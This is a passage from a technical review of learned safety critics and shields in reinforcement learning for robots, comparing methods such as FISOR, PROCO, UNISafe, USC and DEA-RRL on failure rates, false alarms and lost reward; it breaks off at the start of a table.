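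They also tried three strengths of the correction, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and found nearly the same performance. The method may be easy to tune, or its advantage may come mostly from the shield or the small policy updates rather than the reversed loss. A run without the correction ($\alpha = 0$) would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they do not report one.

The larger problem with applying these results to offline-trained critics is that the conservative critic learns mainly online, where the failures of the agent it guards correct its underestimates of risk. The only offline test added 1,000 recorded transitions, the equivalent of two full episodes, to the car's data before training. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved most. Some of the improvement may come from more informative labels, because these transitions were labelled by whether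 the car was in a trap, whereas the ordinary failure signal comes only after 25 steps in traps.

### Learning only from recorded actions

A training method can also avoid estimating the risk of untried actions instead of correcting those estimates. The estimates are used when the training target is computed from the safest next action, and a search for that action tends to select one whose risk the network underestimates. Searching only the recorded actions would solve this, but a robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so most states have only one recorded action to choose from.

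Expectile regression avoids this problem. Ordinary regression minimises squared error, so it predicts an average. Expectile regression weights errors on one side more heavily, which moves the prediction towards one end of the range. The network can then estimate how safe the safer recorded actions are in a given kind of state, without needing any new actions to be proposed.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, use it in a method called FISOR. Their critic $Q_h(s,a)$ is of the reachability type and estimates the worst constraint value $h$ still to come. Positive values of $h$ mean a violation, so here a positive score is unsafe. A second network $V_h(s)$ learns from recorded actions by minimising

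$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u > 0]\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, an action that is safer than the current estimate has a weight of 0.9 and a riskier one has a weight of 0.1. Suppose that half of the recorded actions in similar states score −1 and half score +1. The average is 0, but the expectile is −0.8, close to the score of the safe actions. The critic's own target then uses this estimate in place of the minimum:

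$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

No untried action appears anywhere in the calculation, so a wrong guess about one cannot spread to earlier steps.

The estimate depends on how common the safe actions are. If only one recorded action in ten scores −1, the expectile is exactly 0, and if only one in twenty does, it is about 0.36. The critic then treats a violation as unavoidable from that state, although the data contain a safe action. Raising $\tau$ would give more weight to rare safe actions, but also to scores that are low by mistake.

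At deployment, FISOR keeps the agent close to recorded actions. Its policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. Where $V_h$ indicates that the agent can stay safe, the policy imitates only recorded actions with $Q_h \le 0$ and favours those with high reward. In other states, it ignores reward and favours the actions with the lowest risk. The agent draws 16 candidate actions from this policy and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

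FISOR's critic, $Q_h$, therefore mostly scores actions like those it learned from. A shield for a separately trained task policy would lack this protection, because $Q_h$ would have to extrapolate to any untried actions that policy proposed. FISOR handles untried actions by not taking them, which depends on the policy as much as on the critic.

Zheng and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks from the DSRL benchmark with strict cost limits, three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes each. FISOR's average cost was within the limit on all 26. BCQ-Lag, which adjusts a penalty during training, exceeded the limit on all of them. CPQ, which treats untried actions as unsafe, exceeded it on 13. Zheng and colleagues argue that giving untried actions high costs distorts the value function. (Differences in how the two methods extract a policy could also have contributed.)

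FISOR is designed to prevent all violations, and by that standard the results are weaker. Its average cost rounded to zero on only 7 of the 26 tasks. On one car task, the average cost was 0.89 times the limit of 10, or about 9 per episode.

Other parts of the method mattered too. When Zheng and colleagues removed the training for states where a violation seemed unavoidable, costs exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks, with one rising from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit. Replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy also put five of the six over the limit. When they kept the diffusion model but used a sum of future costs instead of the reachability critic to decide which states were safe, returns fell on all eight tasks. A sum of costs is never negative, so small errors make safe states look slightly unsafe, whereas a safe state's reachability score can be well below zero.

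FISOR has no mechanism for handling unfamiliar states. If a bump moves the robot into a state the data do not cover, both $V_h$ and the policy extrapolate, and the agent still takes the best of 16 candidates. The agent has no way to signal that the scores have become unreliable.

### Simulating the missing failures

FISOR's critic, like others, cannot learn to detect danger from data that contain no violations. Xue and colleagues described this problem in robots whose operators stop recording just before a collision. Their method, PROCO, keeps expectile regression and adds simulated failures to the training data.

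PROCO first trains several models of the environment on the recorded data. A large language model then turns a plain-language description of the constraint into a cost function, a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Xue and colleagues instruct the language model to treat states near a violation as unsafe too. They check the program against up to 100 recorded violations, if they have any, and require it to catch them all. It must also flag only a limited share of the safe data. If it fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

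Next, the policy acts inside the learned models, starting from recorded states and with some random noise in its actions. PROCO keeps only those simulated trajectories that include a violation. For these, the critic's target takes the worst next state that any of the models predicts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\, \max_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of predicted next states. If four models predict that the robot stops in time and one predicts a collision, the critic learns from the collision.

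This covers the unseen states that the models can reach from the data, but the critic's risk estimates then depend on the models' guesses about physics. Xue and colleagues prove that the critic identifies every doomed state if the true next state is always among the predictions and every doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that models are rarely that accurate. A second result allows for model error, and its error term depends on how many simulated steps lie between the doomed state and the violation. The cost function therefore labels states near a violation as unsafe too, which reduces the number of steps that must be simulated but causes more false alarms.

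Adding PROCO to existing methods reportedly improved safety performance by over 400% on datasets without violations. Violations cannot fall by more than 100%, so this figure is presumably a ratio of costs. The tests used simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For a new kind of robot, someone would still have to describe in words what counts as unsafe, and the constraint would have to be visible in the variables the program can read.

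### Treating uncertainty as danger

A shield can be more cautious when several critics trained from different starting points (an ensemble) disagree. Suppose five critics give a fast push risk scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. The average is 0.08, so a shield that blocks average scores above 0.1 would allow the push. If the shield instead used the highest score, or added one standard deviation (0.11) to the average, it would block the push.

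Disagreement can arise in any state, including those far from the data, unlike a correction that applies only to recorded states. But a check on the current action may come too late. For example, a robot sliding towards an unfamiliar part of the room may get its first warning when it can no longer stop.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, solve this by counting unfamiliar situations as failures. Their method, UNISafe, starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how the code changes after each action. A reachability critic and a recovery policy then learn entirely from the world model's predictions.

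The world model may wrongly predict that an unsafe action has a safe outcome. In one example, a simulated car drove into an obstacle, which it never did in the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot on the far side. Testing whether the predicted state is familiar would miss this error, because the safe spot is familiar. Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition, meaning the current state and action together.

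They train an ensemble of five predictors (ten for the car), each of which outputs a probability distribution over the next code. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is one predictor's distribution, $K$ is the number of predictors and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. If all five give the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is 0. The outcome is random, but the predictors agree on how random it is. If they give equally narrow distributions in five different places, $u$ is about 1.6, the logarithm of 5. The formula thus separates a lack of data from noise in the environment.

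The safety margin, which in this method is negative for a failure, becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}.$$

Here $z$ is the code, $\ell(z)$ is the margin for known failures, $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration on held-out familiar data. The combined margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the predictors disagree too much. The reachability recursion carries both kinds of failure back to earlier steps, so the critic can reject an action that leads towards unfamiliar states while the robot can still avoid them.

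In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and none that entered the forbidden region. The critic identified 95% of unsafe states, while a version that only checked whether predicted states resembled the training data identified 56%. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the critic identified only 43%.

This test suited the method because the forbidden region was exactly the part of the map that the data left out. In a second car experiment, the car could safely leave the mapped area, but the critic would have scored doing so as a failure because the area outside was unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A robot that relies on cameras usually doesn't have that information.

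Seo and colleagues' larger simulated test used a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. They used 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories as training data and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. They also adapted CQL and COMBO, a version of CQL that adds simulated data, to train safety critics with a conservative loss.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
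|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| World model, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model, successful data only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Critics trained with conservative losses did poorly in this test. The CQL critic replaced few actions and prevented about a fifth of the failures. The COMBO critic replaced more than half of all actions, yet the arm failed as often as with no filter, so frequent intervention is not evidence of safety. Seo and colleagues were comparing these critics with their own method and may have tuned them less carefully. Still, the test is more relevant to offline-trained critics than the original experiments with conservative safety critics, because every filter learned from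 a fixed dataset.

Adding uncertainty to the world model, as UNISafe does, cut the arm's failures from 30% of attempts to 20%, about half the rate without a filter. The version that did not separate noise from lack of data failed slightly less often, but it left 28% of attempts unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that removed blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed the actions from 50 recorded collapses with a filter switched on, and UNISafe allowed fewer collapses than the filter that didn't account for uncertainty. Replayed actions don't adapt to the filter, so this test doesn't cover a policy that learns to exploit the critic's mistakes.

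UNISafe tries to keep the robot out of unseen states. It assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction occurs. If someone bumps the robot or changes the lighting, the robot may end up in an unfamiliar state even if all its actions were familiar. The recovery policy is then as unreliable as the other components trained on the same data. The world model can also be wrong about situations that resemble its training data.

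Seo and colleagues add a rule that halts the robot and asks for human help if even the recovery action has high uncertainty. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a better fallback for an arm bolted to a table than for a walking robot.

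## How much reward does caution cost?

A shield that prevents failures can also leave tasks unfinished, as in the block-pulling test of Seo and colleagues. Some loss of reward is unavoidable. If the quickest safe way to move the milk carton takes ten seconds and the quickest way overall takes six, even a perfect critic adds four seconds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss, which arises when risky behaviour earns more reward, as worth accepting in many applications. But a shield with an imperfect critic can lose much more reward.

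### Where the reward goes

A false alarm reduces reward by the difference in value between the rejected action and its replacement. The milk robot loses little if the shield slows a harmless push from 5 centimetres per second to 4, and more if it pulls the arm back. Ju and colleagues therefore use projection, and add a term to the policy's training that makes interventions rarer. False alarms tend to be more common where the critic predicts badly. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses the worst estimate from several critics. The shield was more cautious with a simulated running robot, the task with the largest prediction error.

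A single false alarm can waste many steps if it hands control to a recovery policy. If the critic raises two false alarms per 100 task steps and each recovery lasts ten steps, the robot spends a sixth of its time on unnecessary recoveries.

The agent may also never discover the best strategy. If the best grip on the carton lies beyond a range of grips that the critic wrongly rejects, the task policy gets no data about it and learns a worse one. Counting interventions won't reveal this loss, because a policy that has learned to avoid the rejected grips no longer triggers the shield.

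Other losses are temporary. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* relies on a model that improves with experience. Reward dropped when the shield first changed, after 1,000 episodes, but recovered as the policy adapted, so a test that ended soon after the change would have overstated the loss.

A shield can also raise reward if failures end episodes early. For example, an agent that earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps, with a 1% chance of failing at each step, earns about 99 per episode on average. A shield that cuts the chance of failure to 0.1% but also lowers the reward per step to 0.8 raises this to about 315. If failures didn't end the episode, the same shield would reduce the total from 500 to 400.

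Pranger and Könighofer found that a shield increased reward in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava. With a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Their shield had a correct model of the environment, so a learned critic with more false alarms might increase reward less.

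### Being cautious only where the critic is unsure

A critic that overestimates risk everywhere can leave the policy without guidance. If every direction looks equally dangerous, the policy can't tell which change would make it safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, attribute this problem to the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is meant to be pessimistic mainly where it is unsure. It learns online, with no offline phase, and predicts total future cost rather than the probability of failure. (Bethell and colleagues presented a short version at the AAMAS conference in 2026.)

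USC measures how unusual a recorded step is by how it would change the critic's weights. Let $g(s,a)$ be the gradient of the critic's output with respect to those weights. For a training batch of $B$ samples, the uncertainty is

$$u(s,a) = g(s,a)^\top \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g(s,a),$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is low if many samples would move the weights in the same direction, and high if few would. The critic's conservative correction then gets the weight

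$$\tilde u = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The correction is strongest for steps that are unfamiliar and also appear dangerous. It compares the recorded action with actions drawn at random from the full range of possible actions, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw the alternatives from the policy. Bethell and colleagues argue that drawing from the policy weakens the correction, because a policy that already avoids danger rarely proposes dangerous actions.

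The published formulas don't quite fit this description. The correction appears in the training loss as

$$\tfrac12\,\tilde u\,\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')} - z(s,a)\Big],$$

where $z$ is the critic's standardised score and the $a'$ are the random actions. Minimising this lowers the estimated cost of the random actions, which would make the critic optimistic about them. The text describes the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.

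The uncertainty formula would give nearly every sample a score close to 1 if it were calculated exactly with the tiny $\delta$ listed in the paper. The batch has 64 samples and the network has tens of thousands of weights, so the network can usually adjust its output for one sample while barely affecting the others. But prediction error did rise with the uncertainty score in the paper's tests, so the code may use an approximation that behaves differently.

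A refinement step then tries to reduce the uncertainty. For each of the most uncertain samples, USC averages the recorded costs of similar samples, giving closer ones more weight. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0.2 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 0, the new target is 0.15. USC also limits how far each update can move the critic's predictions, which reduces the damage from bad targets. But averaging assumes that risk changes smoothly, so an unrecorded hole between two safe spots would get a safe score.

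When a proposed action scores above the threshold, the shield generates alternatives by adding random noise to the action and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The policy's training also includes a Lagrangian penalty.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. In four of them, a car had to reach a goal or press the right button without touching hazards. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target smoothly, and in the last, a two-legged robot had to run below a speed limit. The baselines were DDPG without constraints, an ordinary safety critic, the conservative critic, and three methods that train the policy itself to limit cost (PID-Lag, CPO and RCPO). The table gives average reward and average cost per episode during training.

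| Task (cost budget) | Unconstrained | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car to button, easier (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| Car to button, harder (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
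| Robot arm (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running robot (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's main claim is that USC cuts violations by about 40%. This is close to the result on the easier button task, where USC's cost was 37% lower than the unconstrained agent's. On that task, USC earned 16% more reward than the conservative critic but had 8% higher cost. USC had lower cost than the conservative critic in five of the six tasks and higher reward in four, but many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. USC met the cost budget in only two tasks.

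There is clearer evidence that USC's risk estimates are more informative. In the task with 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues compared the slope of each critic's cost map with that of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for USC. In the harder button task, removing the refinement step left reward about the same but raised cost from 6.32 to 8.02.

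The finished policies also differed in how often they completed the task. USC succeeded in all ten runs on each button task. The conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs on the easier task and 80% on the harder one, while the ordinary critic succeeded in 50% on the easier task and none on the harder one. CPO also succeeded every time, but with roughly three times USC's safety cost.

USC's average cost in these final tests was 20.3 in the task with 20 hazards, which would be about 4.1 on the scale used in training, under the budget of 5. The scales seem to differ because the car tasks' final costs are all consistent with averages of ten whole numbers, which suggests that each contact counted as 1 instead of the 0.2 used in training. USC takes longer to train than the other methods, up to twice as long.

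### Blocking only dead ends

A critic can also be too cautious because it expects bad behaviour later, as in the two-state example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous, and never practises on them again. The beginner could safely keep practising with an expert in the car who can take over in time.

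Their method, DEA-RRL, follows Recovery RL but has the critic estimate risk under a different policy. Zhang and colleagues say that Recovery RL's critic uses the task policy, which is untrained during the offline phase and therefore makes many states look dangerous. Their critic uses the recovery policy and is meant to block only actions that lead to dead ends, or unrecoverable states.

In theory, this separates safe states from dead ends exactly if nothing in the environment is random and every dead end leads to a failure within $H$ steps. With the best possible recovery policy, a safe state has a risk of 0, because some sequence of actions always avoids failure. An action that leads into a dead end has a risk of at least $\gamma^H$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, that is about 0.35, so any threshold between 0 and 0.35 tells the two apart. Because the best recovery policy never has a higher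 risk than the task policy, the shield allows every action that a critic for the task policy would allow at the same threshold, and possibly more.

The critic and the recovery policy were pre-trained on 2 million transitions, half from training an ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) agent and half from random actions. The random actions were added because the SAC agent's failures were too similar to one another. The data included only the last 100 steps before each violation. The critic uses expectile regression to avoid scoring untried actions, but the recovery policy may choose one, since it could be better than a recorded action that is certain to fail. A version that chose only recorded actions was unsafe.

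The task policy then learned while the critic and recovery policy stayed frozen. The tests used five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode. Each cell gives the average reward, the share of 500 test episodes that had a violation, and the number of violations during training.

| Task | SAC, no shield | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, static | 2.8 / 4% / 1,642 | 2.8 / 4% / 311 | 2.9 / 2% / 119 |
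| Point robot, dynamic | 17.4 / 52% / 3,330 | 7.5 / 0% / 92 | 20.8 / 2% / 86 |
| Point robot, more hazards | 12.6 / 75% / 12,375 | 1.2 / 8% / 408 | 14.1 / 4% / 236 |
| Car | 16.7 / 73% / 14,850 | 1.8 / 4% / 1,006 | 15.4 / 9% / 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0 / 91% / 31,450 | 7.0 / 22% / 546 | 7.0 / 5% / 706 |

DEA-RRL earned far more reward than Recovery RL in three of the five tasks, but Recovery RL was safer on some measures, such as test violations in the car task. WCSAC, which penalises risk while training the policy instead of using a shield, earned more reward (18.7) than DEA-RRL in the car task and had fewer test violations (3.5%), but it had 6,199 violations during training.

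Zhang and colleagues also added each shield to SAC policies that were already trained. In the car task, Recovery RL's shield replaced 61% of actions, and reward fell from 16.7 to 0.1. DEA-RRL's shield replaced 33%, and reward fell by about half, to 8.2, although they describe this kind of loss as slight.

DEA-RRL's shield may have kept the four-legged robot from discovering better strategies. The robot earned a reward of only 7.0 when it trained with the shield from the start, but 13.3 when the shield was added after training, even though the shield then replaced 78% of its actions. Zhang and colleagues say that the shield made exploration harder and that the agent needed more time. The car earned more when it trained with the shield (15.4) than when the shield was added afterwards (8.2), presumably because its policy had adapted to the corrections during training. These comparisons are only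 suggestive because it is unclear whether the shield was active during tests of the policies trained with it.

### How good does the recovery policy have to be?

A wider safety boundary lets the agent get closer to danger, where fewer actions can still save it. If a recovery policy succeeds in 95% of last-moment rescues and the agent needs 20 of them in an episode, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. A shield that intervenes earlier raises more false alarms, but if its first correction fails, there may be time for another.

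The proof assumes an optimal recovery policy, so it doesn't say how much safety a mediocre one provides. *ProSh* (2025), which also uses a critic for a backup policy, gives a rough idea of how accurate the critic must be. Its bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 99 times the error. As the error approaches zero, the shielded agent approaches the best reward possible within the budget.

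An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a safety critic's accuracy also affects reward. They modified Recovery RL to plan over several steps, as DEA-RRL does, but without DEA-RRL's protection against scoring untried actions. The modified version was less cautious than the original but still intervened often and earned little reward, which they attribute to errors in scoring untried actions. Evaluating the recovery policy was therefore not enough, as Wang and colleagues also found.

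Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often rescues succeeded, and they didn't deliberately weaken the recovery policy to see how violations changed. DEA-RRL's results depend on a small threshold, used as a safety margin for errors and randomness, and on a large dataset with many failures. A less well-trained recovery policy might make the wider boundary unsafe.

The size of its advantage over Recovery RL is also uncertain, because Recovery RL kept updating its critic during training and the two methods therefore differed in more than their boundaries. However, *Learning Barrier Certificates* also reports that Recovery RL did not earn reasonably high rewards with the chosen settings, so its low reward is not limited to these tests.

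### Measuring the trade-off

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned all their methods to maximise the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.$$

An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. One with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 101/11, or about 9.2, so the ratio ranks it lower despite its 90 extra successes. This ranking is right if avoiding one violation is worth more than nine successes, as it might be with a delicate surgical robot. If a violation only means picking up a toy block, the second agent is clearly better. The ratio gives the user no way to specify which case applies.

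The first violation also lowers the score far more than later ones. With 100 successes, the first cuts it from 101 to 50.5, while the eleventh cuts it only from 9.2 to 8.4. One lucky run can therefore raise the average over runs a lot. If every run has 100 successes, nine runs with 10 violations each and one with none average 18.4. Ten runs with 5 violations each average only 16.8, although they have 50 violations in total instead of 90.

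Wang and colleagues first check whether one method has both higher reward and lower cost than the other, and use ratios only if neither does. Another option is to compare violations only among methods that can do the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* reports that learning its critic online cut violations by 87% and 83% compared with the only two baselines that consistently solved its large-map task. Neither approach determines how much reward is worth giving up for fewer violations.

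Comparing reward at a fixed violation budget lets the user set the limit. With a budget of 5 violations, only the agent with 10 successes qualifies. With a budget of 10, the agent with 100 successes ranks first. But a strict cut-off can favour a useless policy. In Bethell and colleagues' easier button task, PID-Lag was the only method whose average training cost was within the budget of 5. It earned a reward of 2.49, and its finished policy never pressed the right button in ten runs. USC exceeded the budget by about 1 and succeeded every time.

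Experimenters can compare methods without choosing a single violation budget by training each method at several thresholds and plotting reward against violations. If one method's curve is higher at every level of violations, that method is better for any budget. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, so one may suit a surgical robot and the other a toy. *SHAPO* (2026) compares methods by such a frontier. It also reports total failures and how often episodes have extremely high costs, which an average can hide.

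Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold for both Recovery RL and DEA-RRL on one point-robot task. At equal thresholds, DEA-RRL was about as safe and earned much more reward. Testing several thresholds gives better evidence than testing one, but a score of 0.1 means something different for each critic, so plotting reward against violations would be a fairer comparison. Testing many thresholds also requires many training runs, and each may involve failures, so it is much easier in simulation than on a real robot.

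All these measures depend on which failures the experimenter counts. Zhang and colleagues don't include the violations in their offline data when they count training violations. Half of these data came from training an unshielded SAC agent, and in the car task such an agent had 14,850 violations. If the data came from a real car rather than a simulator, collecting them to build the shield could cause far more failures than the 786 that occurred while using it.

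## Should the critic keep learning during deployment?

A critic that makes mistakes in new situations could learn from what happens there. But because the critic blocks some actions, it also influences which of its mistakes the new data can reveal.

### Which mistakes can new data correct?

Suppose the critic wrongly allows a fast push on the milk carton. The push sometimes breaks the carton, and each breakage raises the estimated risk until the shield blocks the push. If the critic instead wrongly rejects a gentle tilt, the robot never tilts the carton and so never gets data showing that tilting is harmless, and the false alarm may be permanent.

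A simple tally illustrates the difference. Let the critic's initial score $q_0$ count as much as 50 earlier tries, so that after $n$ more tries with $f$ failures the score is

$$\frac{50\,q_0 + f}{50 + n}.$$

The shield blocks any action whose estimated failure probability is above 0.1. If a push starts at 0.02 but actually fails 30% of the time, its estimate reaches the threshold after about 20 tries, including six failures. If a tilt starts at 0.3 but actually fails 2% of the time, its estimate would take about 125 tries to fall to the threshold, including two or three failures. But the shield blocks the tilt from the start, so its estimate stays at 0.3.

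A neural network critic can correct some false alarms even if the agent never tries the blocked action. Many harmless pushes at 4 centimetres per second may lower its score for a push at 5. Old records can also help, but only if they already show where the blocked action leads. In the two-state example, a critic that assumes random future actions rejects "fast" in state 1. If the critic later assumes shielded actions, the old record of moving from state 1 to state 2 gets a new target of 0, and the false alarm disappears.

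A frozen critic keeps both its false-safe errors and its false alarms, and a task policy that is still learning may come to exploit the false-safe errors. An updated critic corrects false-safe errors when actions it allowed lead to failures, but it keeps many of its false alarms, so it may become more cautious over time. To correct the remaining false alarms, the agent has to try some blocked actions, including some that the critic was right to block.

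### Trying blocked actions on purpose

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that keeps learning during deployment. Its shield uses a model of the environment instead of a critic. The user specifies which states can follow which, and the agent learns how likely each transition is. For each transition, it keeps an interval of plausible probabilities that narrows as it collects data.

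A model checker, a program that computes the probability of reaching a given set of states, recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals. It allows an action if the agent could then continue for 100 steps with at most a 5% chance of failure. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose chance of failure is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

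A shield based on worst-case estimates can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has barely tried. The researchers therefore have the agent ignore the shield and choose a random action 5% of the time. In a variant where the shield also restricted these random actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding better routes in two of the five test environments.

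Random testing can be very slow. As long as the data agree with the starting interval, the upper end of the interval after $n$ tries and $k$ failures is

$$u = \frac{10\,u_0 + k}{10 + n},$$

where $u_0$ is its starting value. If $u_0$ is 0.99, an action that immediately causes a failure 1% of the time needs about 235 tries before $u$ falls below 5%. With four actions to choose from, random exploration picks a particular one on 1.25% of visits to a state. Once the shield blocks the action, 235 tries would take almost 19,000 visits to that state.

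The remaining false alarms probably explain much of the lost reward in one environment, where the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. After training with the adaptive shield, the agent earned a reward of 8.3 and was unsafe in 3.9% of episodes. With a shield calculated from the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5%. Without a shield, it earned 30.4 but was unsafe in 99%.

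False alarms can also make an agent less safe. In another environment, an aircraft must keep its distance from a second aircraft that changes altitude at random. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along that route and made it look safer than less explored ones. The shield then kept the agent on this route, even though a safer one might have existed. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

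Deliberately chosen tests should waste fewer tries than random ones, and the researchers suggest favouring states and actions with little data. Actions close to the threshold are good candidates. A push slightly above the permitted speed is less likely to break the carton than one at twice that speed, and its outcome is more informative about where the limit should be. SQRL similarly favours actions just below the threshold during pre-training, but those actions have already passed the check, so they test false alarms only indirectly.

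### A guardrail that learns around a fixed policy

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) freezes the task policy and trains only the safety system around it. This suits a robot whose controller comes from another company and can't be retrained. The work, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, studies collision avoidance entirely in simulation.

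Their critic estimates both the risk of a collision and a "soft" cost that rises when the robot gets close to an obstacle or moves towards it. The offline data include ordinary attempts at the task as well as random, obstacle-avoiding and collision-seeking behaviour. The critic and a recovery policy then learn online for 100,000 to 200,000 steps. When a proposed action looks moderately risky, the guardrail searches for a similar but safer action. When an obstacle is very close and the estimated risk is high, the recovery policy takes over.

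| Task | Episodes with a collision, without → with guardrail | Task success, without → with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 59% → 29% | 94% → 94% |
| Large maze | 65% → 41% | 82% → 81% |
| Arm reaching past obstacles | 70% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Arm carrying an object over a wall | 94% → 13% | 90% → 95% |

In the carrying task, the guardrail sometimes improved success because the unprotected arm could get stuck against the wall until time ran out. Recovery RL never completed this task at the threshold used in training. At a higher threshold it succeeded in 92% of attempts, but the arm hit the wall in 97% of them. The results for both arm tasks come from a single training run, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

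These results support the guardrail as a whole, but they don't show that online learning was responsible, because Chen and Nan don't compare the guardrail with one frozen after the offline phase. They also measured the collision rates after online training, so the rates leave out collisions during that training. When Chen and Nan added a new wall to the large maze, the guardrail cut the share of episodes with a collision from 70% to 44% without further training. The critic may generalise well here because its inputs describe the robot's position and movement relative to the nearest obstacle, which the simulator measures exactly.

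### How updates can make a critic worse

An updated critic can forget earlier failures, so Chen and Nan draw 20% to 25% of every training batch from the offline data. In the maze, a batch of 256 steps includes about 51 old ones. But if the floor has since become slippery, that fifth of each batch is outdated data from a dry floor.

Successful interventions can also make the critic underestimate risk. Suppose a robot heading for a wall would hit it 80% of the time, but the shield prevents 19 out of 20 of these collisions. The collision rate in the data is then only 4%. If the critic learns from this to rate heading for the wall as safe, the shield stops intervening and the rate returns to 80%. Chen and Nan compare this to medicine, where the patients at highest risk are the most likely to be treated, and successful treatment can make their condition look harmless.

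Recording the executed action avoids the simplest version of this mistake, because the record then shows that the robot turned away and did not crash. But earlier actions that brought the robot near the wall also get lower scores, and those scores are correct only while the shield keeps working. Chen and Nan raise this problem as a possibility but don't measure whether it occurred. In their carrying task, the guardrail did not intervene during the first 20,000 of 200,000 online steps. Data from that period show what the task policy does on its own, but collecting such data on a real robot would mean allowing collisions.

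If the task policy is also learning, every change to the shield changes the outcomes of the policy's actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* varied the number of episodes between shield updates. Each cell gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant avoiding a predator | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
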